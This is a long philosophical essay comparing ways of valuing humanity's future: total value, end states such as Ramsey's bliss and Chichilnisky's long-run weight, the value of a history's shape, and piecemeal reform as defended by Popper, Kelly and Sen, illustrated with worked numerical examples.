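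Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are few and not very plausible. But they acknowledge that, on views without a ceiling, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. That implication is equally uncomfortable, and someone who finds it harder to believe than the oddities of the joint method has a reasonable case for an easygoing view.

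Moorhouse and MacAskill also do not settle the matter by averaging across views. In one illustration, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling on value and 0.8 on each of two views with one, so on those two it is mostly great but not quite near-best. Equal confidence in all three views gives an average of about 0.53. But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. They object that, with this method, someone who learned that the reachable universe was a billion times larger would have to give the view without a ceiling about a billionth of its previous weight in decisions of a known size. They think that view should count for more, at least in choices among futures better than extinction, though they call such comparisons very thorny.

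The disagreement affects which work should take priority. MacAskill supposes, in line with his rough estimates, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. If surviving civilisations could instead expect 80 per cent of the best feasible value, as they might on an easygoing view, each improvement would add 16 per cent. These figures measure only the size of the two problems. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against prioritising the second is that people may be unable to make surviving futures better.

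Describing a future as worth a small fraction of the best feasible value can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online exchange about the series, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren or hollow, but it could be the present world with all its pain removed.

### Ramsey's distance from bliss

Economists have built the end state into their formulas more directly. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyment, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". But the community in his model lasts for ever, so total enjoyment could be infinite under many different plans. He therefore measured how far each plan falls short of a goal.

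He called the goal *bliss*, the highest rate of enjoyment that the economy could provide, or at least approach. A nation reaches it when more capital would no longer increase its income or leisure, or when more of either would no longer increase people's enjoyment. The shortfall at any time is *B* − *U*, where *B* is bliss and *U* is enjoyment at that time minus the burden of work. The best plan minimizes the total shortfall over all time.

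This gives the end state priority, but the path still matters. Suppose that bliss is 9 and that the four histories continue forever at their final levels. Rise falls short of bliss by 4 in every later period, so its total shortfall is infinite. The total shortfalls of Steady and Fall are also infinite. Late falls short by 9, 9, 9 and 7 and then by nothing, for a total of 34. It is infinitely better than the others because only it reaches bliss. But a history that went 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and stayed at 9 would have a total shortfall of only 20, so it would beat Late because of its path.

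The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple way to find the best rate of saving. Suppose that a nation should save *z* pounds this year but spends one of them instead. It needs about 1/*z* of a year longer to accumulate the same capital, so its whole approach to bliss slips by that much. In effect it exchanges 1/*z* of a year of bliss for the same time at its present level, a loss of (*B* − *U*)/*z*. If the nation is saving the right amount, the loss exactly equals the enjoyment from the extra pound, *u*. Multiplying both sides by *z* gives the rule:

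*z* × *u* = *B* − *U*

In Ramsey's example, a family has an income of £500 a year. Spending £200 gives it 3 units of enjoyment, bliss is 8 units, and an extra pound is worth about one-sixtieth of a unit. If the family saves the other £300, the amount saved times the value of an extra pound is 300/60 = 5. This equals the gap between bliss and the family's current enjoyment, 8 − 3 = 5, as Ramsey's rule requires. Ramsey noted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally recommend.

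Applying the rule requires knowing the height of bliss, but not what people will do with their wealth when they get there, or how the economy will produce it, except as far as this determines the height. A mistake about the height changes how much the family should save. If bliss were 10 instead of 8 and nothing else changed, they should save nearly £350. The height is also hard to estimate when moral views differ as widely as those above. People who disagree about whether the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 or 0.0001 disagree about how far it lies below bliss.

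Ramsey also had to assume that the population never changed, that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings, and that no disaster would destroy them. He considered wars and earthquakes the most serious omission. Like the totals for large *N*, his argument depends on the end state lasting after people have made sacrifices to reach it.

### A separate weight for the long run

Ramsey's method also often fails to give a ranking, as the economist Graciela Chichilnisky found. With bliss at 9, Rise and Steady both have infinite shortfalls, so the method can't rank them, even though Rise settles at 5 and Steady at 3. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky 1996) raises a similar objection to the overtaking criterion, which ranks one path above another if its running total moves ahead and stays ahead. This criterion ranks Rise above Steady, but it can't rank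 two paths that keep overtaking each other.

Chichilnisky proposed a measure that ranks every path and satisfies two conditions, which she explains in *Sustainable development* (2010). The first rules out a *dictatorship of the present*, in which nothing after some date affects the ranking. The second rules out a *dictatorship of the future*, in which no finite number of generations, however large, can affect the ranking. A discounted sum violates the first condition. Because she sets an upper limit on each generation's well-being, the combined contribution to the sum of everyone after a distant enough date is as small as one likes. A long-run average violates the second, because the first million generations have no effect on an average over infinitely many.

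Her solution is to add the two together. One version is

*W* = (1 − *α*) × *D* + *α* × *L*

Here *D* is a discounted average of well-being over all generations, *L* is the level that well-being approaches in the long run, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the long run. Chichilnisky proved that, under some technical conditions, every measure that meets her requirements combines a discounted part and a long-run part in this way.

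In the table, each history stays at its final level forever, and the discounted average weights each period half as much as the one before.

| History | Discounted average | Long-run level | *W* at *α* = 0.2 | *W* at *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 1.94 | 5 | 2.55 | 3.47 |
| Fall | 4.06 | 1 | 3.45 | 2.53 |
| Steady | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Late | 0.69 | 9 | 2.35 | 4.84 |

At *α* = 0.2 the order is Fall, Steady, Rise, Late, and at 0.5 it is reversed. Chichilnisky's conditions rule out only the two extremes, so they allow both orders, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give the end state.

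The formula gives almost no weight to the time between the near future and the infinite one. A golden age that began in the hundredth period and lasted for a million periods would add almost nothing to the discounted average and nothing to the long-run level. Most people who care about the distant future care about ages like this. And if civilisation must end, the long-run level is the same for every path. Chichilnisky assumes an endless world to avoid having to know the final date. For a finite world, she describes giving extra weight to the last generation, but it is hard to see why the people who happen to live last should count for more.

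### Why there may be no best path

Another difficulty with Chichilnisky's formula is that, in a class of models that includes Ramsey's, no path has the highest score, as Asheim and Ekeland (2015) explain in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*. The long-run part of the score is higher if people eventually move to a better lasting state, but the discounted part is always higher if they move later.

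For example, suppose a society lives at level 5. It can give up one whole period, living at 0, and then enjoy level 6 for ever. The long-run level is 6 whenever it makes the move, so only the discounted average depends on the date. With each period again counting for half as much as the one before, and *α* at 0.5, moving in the first period scores 4.5. Moving in the second scores 5, in the third 5.25, and in the fourth 5.375. Each further delay raises the score towards 5.5 without reaching it, so there is no best date to move. Yet never moving scores only 5, because the long-run level then stays at 5.

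Asheim and Ekeland point out that the formula is also inconsistent over time. If the society plans to move in the tenth period, the people alive then will discount from their own date and find it better to wait one more period. A society that reconsiders its plan every period will therefore never move.

These results don't hold in every model. Figuières and Tidball (2012), in *Sustainable Exploitation of a Natural Resource*, confirm that there is no best path for a renewable resource, such as a fishery, when the discount rate is constant. But they find that a best path generally exists for a resource that people can only use up, and for a renewable one if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. Where no best path exists, they suggest choosing only among mixtures of two plans, the one with the highest discounted sum and the one that leads to the highest level the resource can support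 indefinitely.

Asheim and Ekeland instead treat the choice as a game between generations, each of which expects its successors to apply the same formula. Where capital is scarce and highly productive, they find the same outcome as under ordinary discounting, so the extra weight on the long run has no effect. Where the stock is less productive, as a large but slowly growing natural resource might be, the extra weight can lead to more conservation, because each generation understands that running down the stock now would also harm the infinite future.

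The trouble comes from combining concern for the end state with impatience, and Ramsey's measure avoids it in the example. If bliss is 6, moving at once gives a total shortfall of 6 and each period of delay adds 1, so the best plan is to move immediately.

### The record of utopian blueprints

The most familiar objection to judging futures by their end states comes from history. The term "utopia" comes from Thomas More's 1516 book, in which the ideal society has slaves. The rulers of Plato's ideal city censor its poets and arrange who has children with whom. Real attempts to build ideal societies have been far worse. Soviet and Chinese communists forced peasants into collective farms in the name of a society without exploitation, and the famines that followed killed tens of millions of people. The philosopher Karl Popper made such dangers central to his critique of utopian planning.

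Defenders of the end-state view can reply that end states may matter even if the blueprints for them are bad. People who reject Plato's city are mostly objecting to what it would be like to live there permanently, which is a judgement about an end state. If near-best futures are a narrow target, we should also expect most blueprints to miss it. In the product model, a blueprint that gets four factors out of five right can still describe a society that is worth very little. Alongside his claim about how much futures differ, MacAskill therefore warns that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake.

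The reply answers the complaint that the ideals were bad, but the famines raise a different problem. By the arithmetic at the start of this argument, a permanent improvement outweighs almost any temporary suffering, but that could justify the famines only if the planners were right about where they were going. A long future multiplies the harm from failure as well as the benefit from success. Suppose a plan would replace a lasting level of 5 with 5.1 if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. However long the future, the plan is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 98 per cent. If success would bring 9 instead of 5.1, a chance above 50 per cent would be enough, so planners who promise the most need the least confidence for their plans to look worthwhile. The record of past blueprints is a strong reason to doubt that such planners have even that much chance of keeping their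 promises.

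## The case for value in the path itself

People who judge a future by its total or its end state can still condemn the famines that collectivisation caused. But many people think their reasons for doing so are incomplete, because how a society reaches its goal can make its history better or worse in itself. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for individual lives.

### Two lives with the same sum

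In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman describes two lives. One runs from a deprived childhood through years of struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other runs from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disaster and a miserable old age. He supposes that each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the moments add up to the same total, but he expects most people to think the rising life is better.

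*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) quotes a numerical version from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Over five twenty-year periods, one person's levels of well-being are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another's are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each life totals 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, anyone who judges lives by adding up the periods would have to call it the better life.

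Velleman also objects that, if only the sum mattered, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest total value a life could have. Readers of a biography don't think the subject's happy childhood guarantees the whole life a minimum value.

Velleman does not think later years count for more just because they are later. He suspects that a politician who could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would not care which. The politician would care if the early decade led to a collapse and the late one rewarded a long struggle. On this account, later events can change what earlier ones mean, and that meaning affects how much the earlier events contribute to the life. If the politician finally wins an election, his years of toil turn out to have been a good investment, but if he wins the lottery instead and retires, they turn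 out to have been unnecessary, even if he is just as well off from then on.

### Rival explanations

Dorsey compares five explanations of why a life's shape might matter. A decline might cause further harm, such as regret. People might want their lives to improve, so a decline would frustrate that desire. Good things might count for more when they come later, as the philosopher Michael Slote suggested. Losing well-being might be bad in itself, as Joshua Glasgow holds, so that a person is harmed by the drop as well as by the low level that follows. Finally, an upward slope might only be a sign of something else that matters, such as success in a long-term project. Dorsey defends this last explanation, which is close to Velleman's view.

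Dorsey rejects the appeals to harm and desire because the rising life still seems better to him when nobody regrets a decline or has any wish about the shape of a life. He uses smaller cases against Slote and Glasgow. One weekend begins with a great evening on Friday, followed by a hangover on Saturday and a partial recovery on Sunday. Another begins with the hangover and ends with the great evening. If rising sequences were better in themselves, the second weekend would be better. Dorsey sees no real difference between the two, but Glasgow accepts that there is one.

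Dorsey also imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that give one of them steadily more pleasure and the other steadily less. He thinks the order could hardly matter, since neither person is doing anything that could succeed or fail. And a footballer whose career peaks at thirty-three can have as good a life as a baseball manager who wins his greatest title in his seventies, because each peak suits the career.

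Other philosophers disagree about why the slope of a life matters. Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, argues that people's desires can explain all the value in a life's shape. *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life* argues that self-realization explains this value better than narrative does.

If the shape of a life is good or bad for someone, it is also hard to say when. Campbell (2014), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, distinguishes two curves. One plots basic goods such as happiness and knowledge. He thinks a steady decline in these can be bad for a person at every moment of her life, though only slightly compared with the goods themselves. The other curve plots everything that is good or bad for her at each time. If its shape benefited her at some moment, the curve would have to include that benefit, which would change its shape. A benefit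 that came at no particular moment would be strange. Campbell imagines someone who is told he has suffered a terrible harm of this timeless kind, realises that it is not bad for him now and never was or will be, and decides that he doesn't mind.

Dorsey and Campbell think that what happens at other times can affect how well someone is doing now. For example, a law student's long hours may be worth more to her if she eventually qualifies than if the effort is wasted. Dorsey concludes that one could value the path and still add up the value of each moment. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, objects that, on this view, an athlete's moment of triumph would have been less good if the success went to his head a year later and he drove away his friends.

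Brown also thinks Dorsey's proposal dissolves the original puzzle. If the equal sums include the value of how events are related, neither life is better, and if they leave it out, the sums are not equal. The same applies to Rise and Fall. If the five numbers in Rise already reflect how its periods are connected, its total of 15 is its full value. If they don't, they need revising, and nobody can settle the number for the first period until the last one is over. Ord's curve requires each period to have a value independent of the others, and on either reading the periods no longer do.

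### Is the preference a mistake?

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* argues that a rising life is never better because of its slope. Its example is Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who starts life as an old man and grows younger. One version of Button lives in the normal order, with 2 units of well-being in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and finally 20 in old age. The other lives the same stages backwards. Both lives total 52. At any moment, the Button who ages normally has better things ahead of him and worse things behind him, and it is sensible to want both, but neither wish is about the slope. If the backwards Button's well-being began to rise halfway through his life, he would get the better future he wanted, even though his life would be shaped like a V instead of rising throughout.

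This explanation fits lives better than histories. Masny points out that we can also hope to discover that a long-vanished or extraterrestrial civilisation improved over time, although its future is not ours. But judgments about histories may involve a different mistake. It is hard to believe that a history stops after its fifth period, and if it continues, Rise leaves people at level 5 while Fall leaves them at level 1. Someone who silently imagines a sixth period will prefer Rise for a reason unrelated to its shape.

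### When different people live at different times

The person who struggles early in a life also enjoys the later success, but in a long history these are different people, which removes much of the case for favouring a history that improves over time. Velleman thinks learning from a misfortune can redeem it, while learning just as much from an encyclopaedia would only make up for it. Masny finds this much less plausible across generations. People today have learned a great deal from centuries of discrimination by race and sex, but these lessons do not cancel what the victims suffered.

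The rising history may also be better for no one, since the same people could live equally good lives in Rise and Fall, only at different times. The value of improvement would then have to be impersonal, like the value some people see in a species or a work of art whether or not anyone benefits from it. Anyone who thinks one history can be better than another only by being better for someone must deny that improvement has this value.

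Projects carry over more easily. If a mason dies before her cathedral is finished, her successors can't repay her for a hard life, but they can determine whether her work succeeds or goes to waste. This suggests that a history's shape should matter only where its generations are connected.

### Conserving what has value

Masny tests this with an imaginary world from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which humans live like mayflies. Each generation lays eggs and dies without a trace before the next one hatches. Storms and earthquakes could become rarer over time, making life better, or more frequent, making it worse. Masny judges these two histories equally good. He says the same about a world like ours, where generations are connected, if the only change is that fruit and vegetables slowly go from bland to delicious or from delicious to bland.

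Masny then compares two histories of equality. In one, people start out very unequal and become more equal because they happen to find resources that mainly help the worst off. In the other, people start out equal and lose their equality through neglect. Nobody in the first history learned from a mistake or worked for equality, yet he thinks it is better, because people in the second failed to keep something valuable.

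His explanation combines two claims. One is *conservatism about value*, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen championed. It holds that people have a special moral reason to preserve certain valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. For example, people have such a reason to keep the Golden Gate Bridge even if they could build a more impressive bridge in its place, but not to keep a particular ten-dollar bill. The other is that some acts make the world worse in themselves, apart from their effects. Temkin and Parfit discuss this idea in relation to deception, injustice and broken promises. Masny extends it to the destruction or neglect of valuable parts of a culture, such as languages, traditions, works of art, shared projects and relations of equality. Declines usually involve more of these failures than improvements do, so they are usually worse.

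Masny thinks that failing to conserve something is bad but that succeeding earns no credit, because otherwise people would have a reason to create things just to conserve them. This makes it harder to explain why improvement seems better than staying at the same middling level throughout. He answers that conserving a living practice usually improves it. For example, people cannot keep up the fight against malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year, without looking for better treatments. If nothing improves for many generations, they have probably neglected something. This answer works well for unfinished campaigns but is less convincing for a society that takes good care of its music, languages and friendships and has stopped getting better off.

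Masny's account also depends on what caused a decline. He discusses Easter Island, whose people, according to Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*, used up their timber partly by moving and raising giant statues. Many archaeologists dispute that story, but it illustrates the kind of decline that Masny counts as a failure. If a decline were entirely bad luck, he would not count its downward course against it. For readers who disagree, he makes the weaker claim that failures of conservation are one reason why many declines are worse.

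Conservation can conflict with well-being. The Industrial Revolution destroyed many valuable ways of life, but Masny thinks it alleviated enough poverty to outweigh the loss. About 84 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with less than 10 per cent two centuries later. Conversely, he accepts that a history in which everyone has a better life can still be worse overall if people let enough valuable things decay.

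Masny's practical example is an imaginary substance, Compound X, that would greatly raise living standards until it ran out. If the shape of history did not matter, people could just as well use it up quickly as save most of it for later, other things being equal. Masny would save it and aim for steady improvement. He thinks fossil fuels, fertile soil and a moderate climate together resemble Compound X, and concludes that people today should leave their descendants enough to sustain and develop a valuable culture, not just enough to survive.

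### Counting the changes

Some views seem to value the path but only give different weights to different periods. Suppose someone adds up every change from one period to the next. Rise has four changes of 1, which sum to 4. This is the final level minus the first, 5 − 1. The same is true of any history, because each level in between is added once and subtracted once.

The simple rule used earlier scores a history by its total plus *w* times the change from the first period to the last. It therefore gives the first period a weight of 1 − *w*, the last a weight of 1 + *w*, and every other period a weight of 1. If *w* is above 1, the first period has a negative weight, so making the first generation worse off would make the history better. Masny similarly objects to valuing a pattern of improvement for its own sake, because people could create the pattern just by making earlier lives worse.

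If falls count more heavily than rises, the value of a history depends on its path. Here are two invented histories that both start at 1, end at 5 and total 13.

| Levels | Changes | Sum of changes | Sum if falls count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2, 5 | +4, −3, +3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 5, 5 | +1, +3, 0 | 4 | 4 |

These histories have the same total and the same end state, but counting falls double puts the one without a fall ahead by 3. If we add this score to the total, a period's contribution depends on the periods next to it. For example, raising the third period from 2 to 3 adds 2 if the second period was at 5, because it also makes the fall smaller, but only 1 if the second period was at 2. Masny's view is similar, except that a fall counts extra only if people failed to conserve something.

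This rule has an awkward consequence too. The history 1, 5, 2, 5 scores 13 + 1 = 14. Without its early golden age, it would be 1, 2, 2, 5, which also scores 14 (10 + 4). If falls counted for more than double, it would have been better for the golden age never to have happened. Masny suggests that losing something is bad in proportion to its value but doesn't specify the proportion, so his view leaves open whether the loss of a short-lived achievement could outweigh the good of having it.

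### Unfinished projects

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, gives progress a more direct role. He starts from the feeling that dying out soon would be a shame because humanity has not finished what it started. Some activities, such as making art, have no goal that would complete them, so they can be worth continuing but not finishing. Science does have a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and Knutzen thinks reaching it or getting closer would be valuable. He calls the value of continuing an activity *perpetuation-value* and the value of advancing or completing a project *progress-value*.

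Knutzen argues that progress can matter apart from welfare. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural development or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential, with the same average well-being in both cases. The longer future has more total welfare, but Knutzen finds the shorter one more meaningful and thinks this gives people at least some reason to choose it. He also holds that feeding the hungry may be more important than sending another probe into space, but that only the probe could be a reason for humanity to continue. In his view, people should make sure that nobody goes hungry as long as people exist, but this is not a reason for people to exist.

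Progress towards a fixed goal adds up in the same way as the changes in the table. If scientists start 20 per cent of the way to a complete theory of nature and end up at 90 per cent, they have made 70 percentage points of progress whatever route they took. Valuing that progress means valuing where science ends up. We can test whether the route also matters by imagining a civilisation that finds the complete theory in an abandoned alien library, and so has the understanding without having achieved it.

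Knutzen's comparison with a relay race suggests that the achievement matters too. In a race that lasted several lifetimes, the runners who died early would share the victory with the one who crossed the line. This part of his view concerns the path, because it depends on how earlier work led to the result.

The value of such achievements may have a limit. Knutzen quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's remark that once a life is meaningful enough, a person may have no self-interested reason to want more meaning. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that if collective meaning is like individual meaning, it gives people reasons to prevent extinction that differ substantially from those Knutzen describes. If Wolf's remark applied to humanity, for instance, someone could argue that human history was already meaningful enough.

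Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, appeal instead to what people owe the dead. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond the call of duty, because she reasonably believes it will enable others to achieve a greater good. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that the others wrong her if they fail to promote that good. Knutzen is sceptical of such debts. If they exist, two societies in identical conditions could have different obligations because of what earlier people did.

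### How a good society came about

Robert Nozick made the best-known case for judging a society by its history in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). What he called an end-result principle of justice considers only the pattern of who has what, so two societies with the same pattern are equally just. A historical principle also considers how people came to have what they have. Under Nozick's own historical theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired, or received through a free exchange or gift from someone entitled to it, and justice requires correcting violations of these rules. If a million people each freely pay 25 cents of their own money to watch a basketball player, he gains $250,000, and Nozick sees nothing unjust in the resulting inequality, though a thief with the same amount would have no right to it.

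Nozick treated rights as limits on what people may do to each other. He did not propose counting how well people respected them as part of an outcome's value. On Masny's claim about bad acts, however, an injustice does count against the history that contains it.

To see whether a legitimate origin matters in itself, suppose a dictator imposes an excellent society by force and then retires, while people elsewhere build the same institutions through argument and consent. Fifty years later, the two societies have the same levels of happiness, equality and freedom, and people in both can change their institutions if they wish. Many of us would still think the freely built society has the better history.

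Some reasons for thinking so have nothing to do with the path. Imposed institutions may be fragile, and people who cannot change their institutions lack an important freedom, but neither problem arises in the example. The suffering of the dictator's victims is already counted in the total. The remaining reasons are the wrong of coercing people and, perhaps, the lack of a legitimate origin.

American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's 1947 constitution, and Japanese voters have lived under it through decades of free elections. Some critics object that foreigners imposed it, while defenders reply that the Japanese people have since accepted it as their own. If later consent can make up for a bad origin, then how a constitution began matters less as time passes.

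### How much the path can weigh in a long future

The longer the future lasts, the more easily other value can outweigh a fixed amount of path value. Suppose the freely built society stays at level 5, the dictator's stays at 5.5, and a good origin is worth 20, which is more than the total value of Rise. The dictator's society gains 0.5 on the other in each period, so it catches up after 40 periods, or 40,000 years if each lasts a thousand. A larger bonus would only delay this. If both societies stayed at exactly the same level, the better origin would decide the comparison however long they lasted, but exact ties are unlikely.

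Improvement also counts for less relative to the total the longer it continues. In Rise, the change from the first period to the last is 4 and the total is 15, so with *w* at 1 the change is worth about 27 per cent as much as the total. If the same climb lasted a hundred periods, the change would be 99 and the total 5,050, so the change would be worth only about 2 per cent as much.

Path value can remain significant over the long run if the path keeps producing it. A civilisation that alternates forever between 5 and 2 averages 3.5, so it has a higher total than one that stays at 3. But it also falls by 3 every other period. If we again add the changes to the total and count falls double, it averages about 2 per period over the long run, while the stable civilisation still averages 3. The failures of conservation that Masny describes could recur like this, since every generation inherits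 a culture it can neglect. The value Knutzen describes could keep growing only if people kept finding new projects worth completing.

A bad origin could also continue to matter if it made every later period worse. If an unjust founding reduced the value of each period by 10 per cent, the dictator's 5.5 would count as 4.95, and his society would never catch up. But the founding crime would do a thousand times as much damage over a million years as over a thousand, even if nobody did anything else wrong. Nozick's demand that people correct past injustices gives a more limited reason for the damage to grow. The injustice continues as long as some people hold what their ancestors stole and others go without it, but it can end.

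A fixed penalty for cruelty cannot rule out starving one generation for a better future, because the benefits of a long enough future would outweigh the penalty. Ruling it out requires a limit on what planners may do regardless of the total value, which is how Nozick understood rights. Such a limit can forbid a route to a good future without making that future any less good.

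## Improving step by step without a destination

Planners who expect grand designs to fail, and who refuse to starve anyone for the sake of one, can still try to improve the future. They can fix the most pressing problems they know of, one after another, without picturing an ideal society. If this *piecemeal improvement* works, nobody has to decide which end state would be best.

### Popper's two kinds of engineering

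Popper wrote the classic defence of this approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he contrasted utopian with piecemeal social engineering. Utopian engineers try to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. Piecemeal engineers change one institution at a time to deal with a concrete problem such as unemployment, watch what happens, and adjust.

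One reason to prefer piecemeal reform is that people can learn from it. If a government starts a training scheme in one region and unemployment there doesn't fall, it can see the failure and close the scheme. But if it changes the schools, the courts and the ownership of land in the same year and the harvest then fails, nobody can tell which change caused it. Popper thought a readiness to find and correct mistakes was the whole secret of scientific method.

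He also thought people could agree on evils more easily than on ideals. New kinds of happiness are theoretical, but everyone knows misery from experience, so people with very different ideals can work together against poverty, war and disease. He therefore chose among problems by a rule he called *negative utilitarianism*, which says that public policy should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. He held that a person's suffering gives us a direct reason to help, that we have no similar reason to make a contented person happier, and that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain.

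Popper's third reason was that blueprints invite coercion. A 1951 review, *The Politics of Democracy*, quotes his warning that a blueprint for a whole society requires "a strong centralized rule of a few". When people don't behave as planned, these rulers try to reshape them to fit the plan. They also silence the critics who could tell them the plan is failing. As unexpected results pile up, the rulers have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning". Utopian engineers therefore end up making piecemeal changes anyway, but hastily and with little idea of what works.

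Popper argued that nobody can predict the general course of history, because it depends partly on what people will discover, and nobody can know that in advance. A design for the distant future, even one that nobody tries to impose, must therefore leave out every discovery still to come, including discoveries about what is worth wanting. The argument doesn't rule out all long-range judgements. We can know that extinction would end science without predicting what science would have discovered.

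The weakest part of the case is the assumption that small changes can be reversed. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The release was meant to solve a single problem, but the toads have been spreading ever since. Even Popper had trouble distinguishing piecemeal from utopian engineering. When he wrote the books, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, partly because the outside world did not yet know how badly they had gone.

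The philosopher R. N. Smart objected to Popper's rule about suffering in 1958, arguing that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have to kill everyone painlessly if he could. Popper can reject this conclusion because he also valued freedom and proposed the rule for public policy, not as the whole of morality. But his reformers then need some view about what makes life worth continuing, as well as a list of evils.

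### Protopia and compound growth

The futurist Kevin Kelly defends a more optimistic version. In 2011 he coined the word *protopia* for a future that is always slightly better than the present, perhaps by one or two per cent a year. He describes it as a direction rather than a destination. These gains are almost invisible at the time, but they compound. A quantity that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, and at 2 per cent it doubles in about 35. Over 300 years, the period in which Kelly finds progress hardest to deny, it would grow about twentyfold at 1 per cent and about 380-fold at 2 per cent.

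Kelly thinks a society without problems is impossible because every solution creates new ones. Ships led to shipwrecks, and cheap food led to obesity. He also thinks such a society would be undesirable, since people stop improving things when they have no pressing need to, and one person's utopia could be a prison to someone else. In his view, people gain more choices as problems come and go. Three centuries ago, most people could be farmers or farmers' wives, and perhaps blacksmiths or bakers, whereas someone who leaves a farm for a city today might become a chef, a mathematician or a web designer.

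Kelly also says that progress requires people to create only 1 per cent more than they destroy each year, but that alone would not produce 1 per cent growth. If a society has 1,000 units of good things, creates 101 a year and destroys 100, it gains one unit a year, which is 0.1 per cent. At that constant gain, it would take 1,000 years to double what it has. For growth to compound at 1 per cent, the yearly gain must start at 10 units and rise as the total rises. Knowledge may grow like this, because discoveries help people make more discoveries, but it is harder to believe that fairness or friendship does. Some measures of progress also have a ceiling. If 80 per cent of people can read and the share grows by 1 per cent a year, everyone can read within 23 years and the growth has to stop.

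Kelly acknowledges that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding. At 1 per cent a year, a disaster that destroyed half of everything would erase 70 years of progress, so a civilisation that suffered one every 70 years would not advance in the long run. He therefore wants people to build systems to track asteroids and monitor nuclear weapons. These are long-range aims, although they are meant to avoid certain conditions rather than reach a particular one.

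### Sen on ranking without an ideal

Popper and Kelly both assume that people can recognise an improvement without knowing what a perfect society would be like. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends this assumption in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*). He mainly criticises the philosopher John Rawls, who began his theory of justice by working out the principles of a perfectly just society. Sen calls this the transcendental approach and prefers a comparative one, which involves judging whether one arrangement is more just than another. Abolishing slavery or ending widespread hunger would make a society more just, even if it remained far from perfect.

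Sen argues that knowing the best option is not enough to rank two others. If someone thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world, we still don't know whether she prefers a Gauguin or a Van Gogh. Nor can we simply rank societies by how far they fall short of the ideal, because they can fall short in several ways at once. Suppose one society falls 1 point short of the ideal in liberty and 6 in equality, while another falls 4 points short in each. The first is closer to the ideal if we add the shortfalls (7 versus 8), but the second is closer if we compare each society's largest shortfall (6 versus 4). We can't tell from a description of the ideal which method to use.

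We don't need to know the best option to compare two others. We can choose between a Picasso and a Dalí without deciding what a perfect picture would be, and we can find out whether Kanchenjunga is taller than Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is taller than both.

Sen rejects a possible defence of the transcendental approach, that comparing enough pairs of societies must eventually identify the best one. This holds only if the ranking is complete and consistent and the number of options is finite, and rankings of justice are often incomplete. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Only one can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. A utilitarian, an egalitarian and a libertarian might each give it to a different child, and each would have serious arguments. But we can suppose that they would all rather give it to any of the children than smash it.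 Similarly, people who cannot agree on the best tax rate may still agree that a famine in a prosperous world is unjust.

These arguments succeed for ranking societies. But Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, points out that Sen also does without an ideal in action, because he would have people remove recognisable injustices instead of pursuing perfect justice. We could accept Sen's account of how to compare societies and still doubt this advice.

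### Simmons's reply

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), which defends Rawls, the philosopher A. John Simmons argues against improving society step by step without a destination. He grants that people can compare two imperfect societies without knowing what a perfect one would be. But he argues that a reform may improve matters now and still lead away from a just society, or put it out of reach. Reformers who always take the best next step could therefore end up with a worse society than they would have reached by another route.

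Sen's example of health insurance can illustrate the problem. He suggests that guaranteeing medical care to all Americans would make their country more just. Suppose that in some country 40 per cent of people lack insurance. One reform would persuade employers to cover half of them at once, but the newly insured workers and their insurers would then block any public scheme, so the other half would never get cover. The alternative is a public scheme that would take ten years to pass and then cover everyone. Out of every hundred people, the first reform leaves 20 uninsured permanently, while the second leaves 40 uninsured for ten years and then none. A government that looks only at next year's results will choose the employers' scheme. Over any period longer than 20 years, however, people spend less total time uninsured under the public scheme.

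Simmons is therefore right that ranking the immediate results is not enough. The government in the example also needs to know where each reform leads. But it can compare the two courses, as Sen compares two mountains, without knowing what a perfectly just society is, because universal insurance is better than partial insurance whether or not such a society would have it.

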